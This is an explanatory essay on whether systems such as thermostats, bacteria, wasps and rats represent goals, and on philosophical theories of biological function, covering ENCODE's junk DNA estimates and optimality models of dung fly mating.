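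In the theorem, a system counts as a "model" if it has exactly one action for each state of what it responds to. Suppose the task is to keep a room dark in any weather. A permanently closed shutter does this perfectly, and because its action is always the same, it has exactly one for each kind of weather. The shutter therefore counts as a model of the weather, although we could learn nothing about the weather from it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem's use of low entropy to define success is also strange, because a heater that always leaves a room at 5 degrees is as predictable as one that always leaves it at 20.

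Conant and Ashby admit that regulators that aren't models can be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that their paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper its author has seen. This is harsh, but the theorem doesn't show that a brain must contain anything like a map.

A cow controls its temperature partly by feedback. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the cooling has happened. When an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. The cow corrects for the cause of an error before the error occurs, which a bare thermostat can't do.

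### Models that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If a system keeps itself and its surroundings within some range that an observer calls good, the observer can always interpret the system as holding and consistently updating beliefs about its surroundings.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the room warms or cools by one degree a minute depending on whether the heater is on or off. Once the thermostat is running normally, the room is always at 19 or 20 just after a reading that leaves the heater on, and at 20 or 21 just after one that leaves it off. We can therefore attribute to a thermostat in the "on" state the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. A minute of heating should bring the room to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the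 thermostat switches off and the belief we attribute to it changes to "20 or 21", which fits the reading.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes, however complicated the movements of the door. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes as the detective rules out suspects. They say the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether a goal is represented inside a system, though it gives us a reason to ask how much the system's inner state changes with what it encounters.

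### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that receive a goal as an instruction, such as reaching one state and then another, and choose actions accordingly. If such an agent does well enough on all goals up to some number of steps, we can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that an action succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and that the agent has to try it 100 times. It can aim for at most *r* successes or for more than *r*, and its first move commits it to one or the other. When *r* is 10, a perfect agent aims for more than 10. If we raise *r*, the agent switches goals at 30, because at most 30 successes is then the more likely result. We can infer the 30 per cent success rate from where it switches, even if we have never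 seen the action performed.

For an imperfect agent, let *P* be the true probability, *n* the greatest depth, and *δ* the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in our estimate is then at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

With *P* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001, so deeper goals require more accurate knowledge.

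The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must be able to reach each one from any other, and the environment's probabilities must not change. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

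*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the earlier assumptions, so the result also covers agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random. For the partly random agents, *δ* must be below one half and the estimate is less accurate. Randomness therefore makes an agent's knowledge harder to extract, but the agent still needs that knowledge.

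Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work immediately, but not how likely any action is to work. So when a simple organism responds well from moment to moment, that is no evidence that it has an internal model of the world.

Even for general agents, the theorem shows only that the information is somewhere in the agent's way of choosing, and the agent might not use it to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent has received a goal, so it is an argument that flexible agents must know about the world, not that they must represent their goals.

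### Devaluing a rat's food

Experiments on rats provide more direct evidence that an animal can represent its goal. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then used lithium chloride to make the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, so that some came to dislike the food they had earned and others the food they had been given. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

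Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have discovered then that pressing it brought something nasty. Illness would not have changed a simple link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

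In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses cut back when he devalued the food, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. More practice had made their behaviour less sensitive to its goal. An observer who watched only the training would probably have concluded the opposite, since the rats with more practice had pursued the food for longer.

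Dickinson's second criterion is that the animal must be sensitive to whether its action causes the outcome. Suppose a rat has a 10 per cent chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. If the experimenter adds free pellets so that the chance is also 10 per cent in seconds without a press, pressing no longer gains the rat anything, even though food follows a press as often as before. A rat that tracks what its action causes should then press less.

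But the rat might also press less because the free pellets have made it less hungry, as Powers's account of control predicts. Experimenters can partly rule this out by training a rat on two actions that earn different foods and then giving it one of those foods free. Rats cut back mainly on the action that earns the free food. A general drop in hunger can't explain this difference, though they may have grown tired of that particular food.

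Okasha thinks this criterion is too strict because an animal might act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to work out what would happen if it acted differently. This is a fair objection to making the criterion part of the definition of a goal, but the criterion is still a good test of whether an animal knows what its action is for.

### The difficulty of creating habits in people

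Psychologists expected longer training to have the same effect on people, and one early study seemed to show this. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits in people, and two other groups also failed to reproduce the early result.

Later work has had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile phone game in which longer training did make people less sensitive to a drop in the outcome's value. But the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. This suggests that repetition is only part of what produces a habit.

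*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour. The experimenters had to exclude about half the participants from one version of the task and about 30 per cent from another, and they had not yet checked whether the task measures the same thing as other tests of habit.

The failures mean we can't assume that a person's action has become automatic just because they have done it hundreds of times. They don't show that people lack habits, since people may pay more attention to what they are doing in a laboratory than at home.

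### The digger wasp

In the story that writers on instinct usually tell, a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. She repeats this however often the experimenter moves the cricket. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous among cognitive scientists.

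In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer compared the story with the observations behind it. The story goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket about forty times. But Fabre also found a colony where the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Keijzer followed the later studies up to 1985 and found that the results had always been mixed, that endless repetition was not the normal outcome, and that people had kept telling the story without mentioning the evidence against it.

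The story is also a poor test of whether the wasp is trying to provide for her young, because the experimenter never changes how much food is in the burrow. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends did change the amount, in 1941, with *Ammophila*, a digger wasp that looks after several burrows at once. She visits a burrow before she starts hunting for it that day. When Baerends removed caterpillars before this visit, she brought more, and when he added some, she brought fewer. Changes he made after the visit did not affect how many she brought that day.

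The wasp therefore adjusts to what her young need, but only at one point in the routine. While she is away hunting afterwards, she must retain something from that visit that determines how much she brings. She is more flexible than a fixed mechanism but much less flexible than an animal that could use new information whenever it arrived.

### Planning in *Portia*

An experiment from 2016 suggests that Okasha went too far in concluding, from the rule about horizontal lines, that *Portia* does not plan its detours. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including *Portia*. Each spider began on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one containing prey. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and water surrounded the platform under the tower. To reach the prey without getting wet, the spider had to climb down and take the right one of two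 roundabout walkways. It couldn't see the prey after leaving the tower, and sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to get to the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

A rule that used only what the spider could see at each moment wouldn't explain this, because the prey was out of sight when the spider chose a walkway. The spider must have remembered something it saw from the tower, but not necessarily the whole route with the prey at the end. It might follow horizontal lines with its eyes while still on the tower, find the walkway that connects to the prey, and remember only where that walkway starts. In that case a simple rule would produce a simple plan, so both readings would be partly right.

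An experiment like the one on rats could help show whether the spider also remembers what the walkway leads to. It would test whether the spider still takes the walkway after learning, on the way down, that the prey is no longer worth having.

### The five cases

The marble has no inner representation of the bottom of the bowl. We can therefore easily rule it out as a goal-directed system by looking inside it, which we could not do with the behavioural tests.

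A thermostat represents its goal in a very limited sense, because its setting stands for a temperature and guides the heater. It doesn't search, so it isn't an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

The way the bacterium swims gives us no reason to think it represents a goal, because a rule such as turning less often when the concentration is rising needs neither a stored target nor a model of the surroundings.

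The digger wasp retains information about what a burrow needs and acts on it hours later. This is some evidence of representation, but she does not respond to later changes, which suggests that she represents how much food to bring rather than the goal of a well-fed larva.

The rat is the strongest candidate for representing a goal, but only in some of its actions. After 100 rewarded lever presses, its pressing depends on how much it wants the food, but after 500, the same rat may press for food it no longer wants.

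## Does natural selection give parts of organisms real purposes?

A rat may press a lever because it wants food, but its heart doesn't want anything. A heart removed from the body and supplied with oxygen and nutrients keeps beating for a time, even though it no longer circulates blood. Yet biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, and doctors say that a heart is failing when it pumps too weakly. They are attributing a purpose, or function, to a part of the body without claiming that the part has a goal.

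### Functions and goals

Okasha holds that an organism's parts have functions, while goals belong to the whole organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is the swallow's goal in flying south. We can't always turn a statement about a function into one about the animal in this way.

Behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and they usually coincide. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described a case where he thought they differ. Some freshwater plankton change their depth through the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, so Wright took this to be their goal. He thought the function of these movements was to maintain the plankton's oxygen supply, which normally varies with sunlight.

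Okasha agrees that light is the main cue but thinks Wright was probably wrong about the oxygen. The leading hypothesis is that the plankton avoid predators by changing depth. Okasha also questions Wright's claim that a function can be a further consequence of the goal. If achieving a behaviour's goal brings an advantage, we could call either achieving the goal or the advantage itself the function. The goal and the function clearly differ only when the advantage accompanies achieving the goal without resulting from it.

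By this reasoning, it is uncertain whether the function differs from the goal even in the corrected example. If the predators hunt by sight, dim light protects the plankton, so staying in dim light could itself be the function. If the predators live near the surface for some other reason, dim light only accompanies safety, and the function differs from the goal. In either case, plankton in a tank without predators would presumably still swim down from a bright lamp, pursuing the same goal without the benefit.

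### Wright's formula

Wright's 1973 paper is better known for its definition of function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with reorienting the debate and regards much of the later work as a refinement of its idea. According to Wright, the function of X is Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. X's being there results in Z.

The definition distinguishes functions from side effects well. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. The definition also covers artefacts, since a doorbell is on the wall because it rings.

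But the philosopher Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that the definition is too broad. Suppose a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas results from the leak. By Wright's definition, releasing gas is therefore the leak's function, although the leak is plainly a fault.

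### Selected effects

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by specifying how a thing's effects must explain its presence. On their selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of it. Hearts pumped blood in an animal's ancestors, which helped those ancestors survive and leave offspring with hearts. The leak has no such ancestry. The theory also excludes lucky benefits, such as noses holding up glasses, because they don't explain why people have noses.

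One objection is that William Harvey knew what the heart was for more than two centuries before Darwin explained natural selection. Millikan replies that she is proposing a theory of what functions are, as a chemist might propose a theory of what water is, rather than analysing what people like Harvey meant by "function". This seems a good reply, since Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what made it a function.

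Functions can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of feathers, which may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. If we count all past selection, feathers have all three functions, even in a species that no longer uses them in mating displays. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only recent selection, so that a trait's functions are the effects that have lately kept it in the population. Critics object that "recent" is vague.

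In 2022 the biologist Joshua Christie and colleagues raised another difficulty, that a trait's advantage may depend on how common it is. Some African cichlids eat the scales of other fish, and each has a mouth that bends left or right, so it attacks from one side. Prey learn to guard the side that is attacked more often, which gives the rarer form an advantage. Saying that a mouth bends left because this helps the fish take scales leaves out much of the explanation, since the same mouth would be a disadvantage if too many fish had it. Okasha has answered that this matters less if such populations usually settle into a stable balance. Even so, naming a trait's function may be only a small part of explaining why it is there.

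### Causal roles

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins thought that we attribute functions to explain how a system works. He complained that earlier philosophers had simply assumed that we do so to explain why something is there. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, the heart contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, and the valves contribute to the heart's capacity to pump.

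This theory suits physiology, and it suits palaeontology even better. A palaeontologist can work out from a fossil jaw how the animal bit, but usually cannot discover which effects selection favoured.

This definition runs into trouble because systems have many capacities. A tumour's blood vessels contribute to its capacity to kill the patient, so by this definition that contribution is one of their functions. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that the theory has no principled way to distinguish functions from harmful effects or useful accidents. Some of its defenders reply that investigators choose which capacity to explain, and that a theory of function needn't specify which one.

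Others have tried to restrict the relevant capacities. Boorse counts only contributions to an organism's goals, chiefly survival and reproduction, and identifies these goals by persistence and feedback. His theory therefore has the same difficulty excluding marbles as those criteria do. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter instead say that a part has a function if it tends to improve the organism's chances of survival. But almost any effect would do so in some situation. For example, by holding up glasses, a nose improves a short-sighted person's chances of surviving when they cross the road.

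### Functions in self-maintaining systems

Mossio and colleagues want to explain why a part exists and what it does without referring to natural selection. On their organisational account, a part has a function if it helps maintain a self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, keeps the body alive by circulating blood, which also brings oxygen to the heart's own cells. As in Wright's formula, an effect of the heart helps explain why the heart still exists, but the whole loop takes place within one animal's lifetime.

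A candle flame also maintains itself, because its heat vaporises the wax it burns. Mossio and colleagues exclude it by requiring that a system have different parts that make different contributions. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, add that stable behaviour alone isn't enough, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show it. The source of the standard of success matters, and a cell's standard comes from what it must do to keep itself going. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that many simple non-living systems still meet the organisational conditions. *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* responds by treating the account as a deliberately general model.

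Reproduction is a harder case because a male's sperm does nothing to keep him alive, so on the original account it has no function. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to traits that help to maintain an organisation across generations. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez reply that this turns it into a historical theory like Wright's, because a trait in the offspring now exists as a result of what traits did in its parents.

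### What the organisational account makes natural

In *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Cuciniello (2026) examines whether this approach can show that organisms have purposes using only ordinary physical causes. The answer depends on which version of the approach we use.

The simpler version relies on "closure of constraints". A constraint shapes a process without changing during it, as a blood vessel channels the flow of blood. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. For example, the heart depends on the lungs for oxygen, and the lungs depend on the heart for blood.

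Kant described an organism as both cause and effect of itself. The philosopher Thomas Teufel argues that no physical system can literally be this. If a whole is just the sum of its parts, replacing some of them produces a different whole, so one whole has caused another rather than itself. Cuciniello answers that the pattern of dependence between the constraints persists. An animal can replace the matter in its heart and lungs while they go on supporting each other, and biologists can explain each step mechanically.

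Cuciniello concludes that this version does give organisms a natural purpose, but only the narrow one of maintaining their present organisation. That purpose can explain why someone's remaining kidney grows after they lose the other. But a tadpole appears to work against it when it breaks down the gills and tail that have been keeping it alive.

A newer version therefore adds regulation, meaning control processes that can change the organisation itself. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings use it to argue that a developing animal maintains itself at every stage and isn't heading for an adult form. Cuciniello points out that "itself" then has no clear referent, since neither the parts nor the relations between them have to stay the same. The source of the regulatory processes' standards is also unclear. Supporters of the organisational account sometimes say that these standards evolved, but then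 natural selection still determines the organism's purposes.

Cuciniello tentatively suggests treating the whole lineage as the self-maintaining system. This might solve the tadpole problem, but it would give up much of what made the account distinctive, which was that we could use it to identify functions in a single organism without looking at its history.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, makes a different objection, that the organisational account identifies which physical systems can have purposes but doesn't use those purposes to explain what the systems do. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had. Describing how the cheetah's organs maintain one another doesn't explain why it turned left. Fulda proposes using the organisational account to describe the physical basis of such behaviour, and the animal's goals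 to explain the behaviour itself.

### Four tests

Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, notes that doctors describe many diseases as malfunctions, such as kidney failure or the damage to nerve insulation in multiple sclerosis. The selected-effect theory accounts for this well, because on that theory a part malfunctions if it can't do what selection favoured it for. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that a device can have a function it can't perform. Paul Davies objects that if we define hearts by what they do, something that can't pump isn't a heart and so can't be a malfunctioning one. The natural reply is to identify hearts partly by their structure.

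Cummins accepts that a heart that can't pump lacks the function of pumping. The organisational account seems to have the same consequence, because a stopped heart no longer maintains anything. Its supporters say a part malfunctions if it still helps to maintain the organism but fails to respond properly to regulation. Barandiaran objects that this excludes typical cases of malfunction, and proposes a different organisational standard based on what keeps the organism viable.

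Most mammals stop producing the enzyme that digests milk sugar after they are weaned. The first person with a mutation that kept production going could benefit from milk as an adult, but selection hadn't yet favoured anyone for this. On the selected-effect theory, adult production of the enzyme therefore had no function in that person, while on the other two theories it could have had one immediately.

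New antibodies seem to pose a similar problem for selected-effect theorists, but an easier one. The body makes many kinds of immune cell and multiplies those whose antibodies bind to an invader. Garson extends the theory to cover this kind of sorting within a lifetime, so an antibody can have a function even if the organism's ancestors never met the disease.

**Vestigial organs.** Some blind cave fish begin to grow eyes as embryos, but the eyes then degenerate. If all past selection counts, these remnants are still for seeing, and every fish has malfunctioning eyes. Godfrey-Smith's version avoids this result because it counts only recent selection, which hasn't maintained the eyes for sight. The eyes aren't for seeing on the other two theories either, because they contribute nothing to sight.

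Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact copy of a living person. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced this example in 1987 to ask whether the copy would have thoughts, but we can also ask whether its heart has a function. Although the heart pumps blood as well as the original does, on the selected-effect theory it has no function because it has no ancestors, so it wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped.

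| | Selected effects, all past selection | Selected effects, recent selection only | Causal role | Organisational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart that can't pump | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Lacks the function | Disputed |
| First production of the milk enzyme in an adult | No function yet | No function yet | Has a function | Has a function |
| A cave fish's eye remnant | Still for seeing | Not for seeing | Not for seeing | Not for seeing |
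| The duplicate's heart | No function | No function | Pumps blood | Pumps blood |

Millikan can reply that the duplicate is no more a problem for her theory than an imaginary liquid that looks like water is for chemistry. This is a fair defence of a theory about why real organisms have the parts they do. But a surgeon could treat the duplicate's heart without caring where it came from, so "function" also has a useful sense that doesn't depend on history.

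It is best to accept both senses of "function", as Millikan and Godfrey-Smith do. Natural selection gives a part a purpose in the sense that one of its effects helps to explain why organisms have it. This is a fact about the past that would be true even if nobody had ever thought about it. The second sense is the part's causal role, meaning what it contributes to how an organism works now. Scientists cause confusion when they use evidence for a function in one sense to draw conclusions about the other.

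### How much of the human genome is functional?

The ENCODE Project Consortium is a collaboration that catalogues the active parts of human DNA. In 2012 its paper *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome* reported biochemical functions for 80 per cent of the genome. Just over 1 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, and many biologists had thought most of the rest was junk.

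The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. Activity in one of the 147 cell types studied was enough.

Dan Graur and colleagues (2013) attacked this definition in *On the immortality of television sets*, arguing that biologists should ask which effects selection has favoured. A heart adds about 300 grams to a person's weight, but that isn't its function. Likewise, a protein may bind to a stretch of DNA without that being the DNA's function.

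They also pointed out that random mutations gradually destroy any DNA sequence that selection doesn't preserve. Comparisons between species suggested that selection was preserving less than 10 per cent of the human genome, so if 80 per cent were functional, at least 70 per cent would have functions that mutations could never damage. This argument is strong for DNA whose function depends on its exact sequence, but weaker for DNA that might matter only because it takes up space.

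In *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013), Ford Doolittle imagined applying ENCODE's methods to a lungfish. Some lungfish have about 30 times as much DNA as people do. If researchers found about as many functional elements in a lungfish as in a person, most of its DNA would seem to be junk, or to have only a structural role. If they found many times more, then either lungfish are far more complex than people, or they spread the same functions over more DNA, or the methods count many things that aren't functional in the usual sense. Doolittle saw good reason to accept the last two explanations.

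ENCODE's definition of function is looser than Cummins's, so the dispute over ENCODE is not simply between his theory and the selected-effect theory, as people sometimes describe it. Cummins requires a part to contribute to some capacity of a larger system, and a protein can bind to DNA without contributing to anything.

In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (2024), Brendan Camellato and colleagues tested how much activity to expect from DNA with no evolved information. They built a stretch of about 100,000 bases around a human gene with the bases in reverse order. The reversed DNA was widely active in yeast. In mouse stem cells it was inactive, and the cells packaged it in a form typical of silenced DNA. This suggests that activity may be better evidence of function in mammals than in yeast, although the experiment used only one region and one type of mouse cell.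 But that packaging is itself a reproducible biochemical signature, so a literal reading of ENCODE's definition might count even the reversed DNA as functional.

Other estimates are based on evolutionary constraint. Mutations that make no difference accumulate at a roughly predictable rate. In stretches of DNA where mutations do harm, selection removes many of them, so related species differ less than that rate predicts. Researchers use this shortfall to estimate how much DNA selection has been preserving.

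In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Chris Rands and colleagues (2014) looked for regions with fewer insertions and deletions than expected. They estimated that selection now preserves 7.1 to 9.2 per cent of the human genome, but that only 2.2 per cent has remained under constraint in both humans and mice since their lineages separated. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Matthew Christmas and colleagues (2023) compared 240 mammal species and found that at least 10.7 per cent of the human genome is unusually well preserved.

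| What we count | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| DNA that codes for proteins | A little over 1% |
| DNA under constraint in both humans and mice since they separated | 2.2% |
| DNA under constraint in humans now | About 8.2% |
| DNA unusually well preserved across 240 mammals | At least 10.7% |
| DNA with biochemical activity in at least one cell type | About 80% |

Constraint is close to Godfrey-Smith's idea of function, because it shows that selection has been keeping a sequence as it is. Just as his idea misses new traits, constraint may miss a useful sequence that arose recently. It may also miss DNA that matters only for its length. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher than these estimates, but that is a poor reason to accept 80 per cent.

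Even within the selected-effect theory, the figure can depend on how far back we count selection. Nearly half of the human genome comes from transposable elements, sequences that spread by copying themselves around the genome. Selection favoured these elements for copying themselves, whether or not this helped the organism, so we could say copying was their function. Almost all of them have since lost the ability to copy themselves. If all past selection counts, they are malfunctioning, but if only recent selection counts, most are remnants, like the eyes of the cave fish.

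In 2014 Manolis Kellis and other consortium members accepted, in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, that biochemical activity, evolutionary constraint and the effects of altering DNA provide different kinds of evidence, and they recommended combining all three. This is sensible as long as anyone who reports the result as a single percentage says what "functional" means. The 80 per cent figure was a reasonable measure of how much of the genome is biochemically active, but it was not evidence that selection had given all that DNA a purpose.

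### The five cases

The marble has no selected-effect function and is not part of a self-maintaining system. On Cummins's theory it could still have a function in a larger system, such as a game.

A thermostat's parts have functions because an engineer chose them for what they do. A stuck sensor is malfunctioning even if the room happens to stay at 20 degrees.

The bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel resemble Wright's plankton. They drifted towards a chemical they couldn't use as food, but selection presumably favoured such behaviour because it often led bacteria to something useful. The behaviour can have the function of finding food even when there is none.

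A digger wasp stocks her burrow to feed her young, and this is the behaviour's function whether she represents that outcome or follows a routine. Stocking the burrow does nothing to keep the wasp herself alive, so it has this function on the organisational account only if we include effects across generations.

The rat didn't inherit its lever-pressing, but food rewarded the pressing, which helped keep it going. On Garson's extended theory, the pressing can therefore have the function of getting food. It may keep that function after it has become a habit, even if the rat no longer wants the food.

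## Do organisms maximise fitness, and does evolution have a goal?

Evolutionary biologists who treat an organism as an agent trying to maximise its fitness attribute a goal to the whole organism, as well as functions to its parts. Okasha quotes a textbook on life histories that describes the age at which an organism starts to reproduce as its first "decision". Biologists using this approach work out what a rational agent that cared only about fitness would do in the organism's place, and then check whether the organism does it.

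In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch describes a disagreement over this method. Evolutionary ecologists rely on it, while most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that it can be justified. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "maximise". It can mean that selection raises the average fitness of a population, or that each individual ends up doing the best it can in its circumstances, and either can be true without the other.

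### How long should a dung fly mate?

The biologist Geoff Parker's work on yellow dung flies, which he began in the 1960s, is one of the most widely cited uses of the method. The flies gather on fresh cowpats, where the females lay their eggs. A male finds a female, mates with her and guards her while she lays. She has almost always mated before, so his sperm competes with sperm she has stored.

Parker had no genetic markers to show which male had fathered which eggs, so he irradiated some of the males, as he recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*. Their sperm still fertilised eggs, but those eggs didn't hatch, so he could work out each male's share by counting the unhatched eggs. The last male to mate fertilised about 80 per cent of the eggs on average. A male's share rose with the time he spent mating, but each extra minute added less than the one before.

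The male therefore faces a trade-off, because time with one female is time he can't spend looking for another. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, sets out the calculation. Searching and guarding together take 156 minutes on average, so a male that mates for *c* minutes completes a cycle in 156 + *c* minutes. If he fertilises *E*(*c*) eggs in each cycle, he fertilises them at a rate of

*E*(*c*) / (156 + *c*) eggs a minute.

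This rate is highest if he leaves when the rate at which mating adds eggs falls to his average over the whole cycle. If he leaves earlier, he misses minutes that would have added eggs faster than that average, and if he stays longer, he adds them more slowly. Ecologists call this the marginal value theorem and use the same reasoning to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food.

With Parker's measurements, the best time comes out at 41 minutes. The flies actually mate for about 36. (Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020), in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*, give the prediction as 42.)

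We can roughly estimate how bad a five-minute miss is by assuming that the male's share levels off exponentially and choosing the curve for which 41 minutes is best.

| Minutes spent mating | Eggs per minute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 36 | 99.5% |
| 41 | 100% |
| 60 | 96% |
| 100 | 83% |

On this curve, a male that leaves after 36 minutes loses only half a per cent of his possible rate, so the flies are much closer to the optimum when measured in eggs than in minutes. But the curve is so flat that any time from about 34 to 50 minutes would reduce a male's rate by about 1 per cent at most, which makes the prediction easier to meet than it looks.

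### What a good fit supports

Optimality models do not show that selection has made the flies optimal, and Parker and the biologist John Maynard Smith rejected that reading of them in 1990. Such a model assumes that selection maximises something, and adds assumptions about what the animal can do and what it gives up by choosing each option. When the prediction fails, biologists normally keep the maximising assumption and revise the others, so they are testing whether they have understood the constraints on the animal.

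Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had already attacked this way of working in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They complained that biologists break an organism into separate traits, propose an adaptive story for each one, and treat trade-offs as the only limit on perfection, so that even an imperfect trait counts as a result of adaptation. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. Those in St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to give more weight to such by-products and, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia explains, to the limits that development and ancestry place on what can evolve.

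The objection holds against any model that researchers can rescue by inventing another trade-off. The later dung fly work mostly escapes it. Small males transfer sperm more slowly than large ones and take longer to find and keep a female, so they should mate for longer, and they do. But an early model predicted much longer matings for the very smallest males than Simmons and colleagues report. The model assumed that sperm goes directly into the female's storage organs and pushes out the sperm already there. Microscopy and isotope labelling showed that sperm first enters another chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts then carry it into storage. A model that included this step came close to the observed times for males of every size. The failed prediction pointed to a mistake about anatomy, and other researchers could confirm the correction without using the model.

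Rice makes the related point that a correct prediction doesn't show that a model gives the right explanation. Parker's model assumes that flies reproduce asexually in an infinite population, which nobody believes. We need separate evidence that the trade-off in the model is the one that shaped the behaviour. There is a fair amount of such evidence for the dung flies, because Parker measured the search times and the diminishing returns instead of adjusting them to fit.

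The model also includes only the male's fitness. A female could start laying within 16 minutes of arriving, so a long mating uses up her time too. If she has any influence over when it ends, the observed mating time may be a compromise that is best for neither of them.

In *Three kinds of adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith separates several claims that are mixed together in the dispute over adaptationism. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection has a unique power to determine how organisms turn out, a claim biologists have to test. Explanatory adaptationism holds that apparent design is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. Someone could believe this even if few traits were adaptations. The dung fly evidence supports the empirical claim only for one trait of one species. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) argues that optimality models will remain part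 of biology whatever happens to adaptationism. This seems right, because a model that identifies the trade-offs behind one behaviour is useful even if many other traits are by-products.

### Selection can lower average fitness

Suppose animals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parent did.

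If a fraction *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator has 3*x* offspring on average and a defector has 1 + 4*x*. The defector always has more, so defectors spread. The population average is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls as *x* falls. Starting with 90 per cent cooperators, selection produces the following.

| Generation | Cooperators | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
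| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 7 | 5% | 1.16 |
| 10 | Almost none | 1.00 |

If one defector appears in a population of cooperators, selection alone eventually lowers average fitness from 3 to 1. Average fitness is then at its lowest, even though each defector's fitness is as high as it can be given what the others do, because a defector that switched to cooperating would have no offspring.

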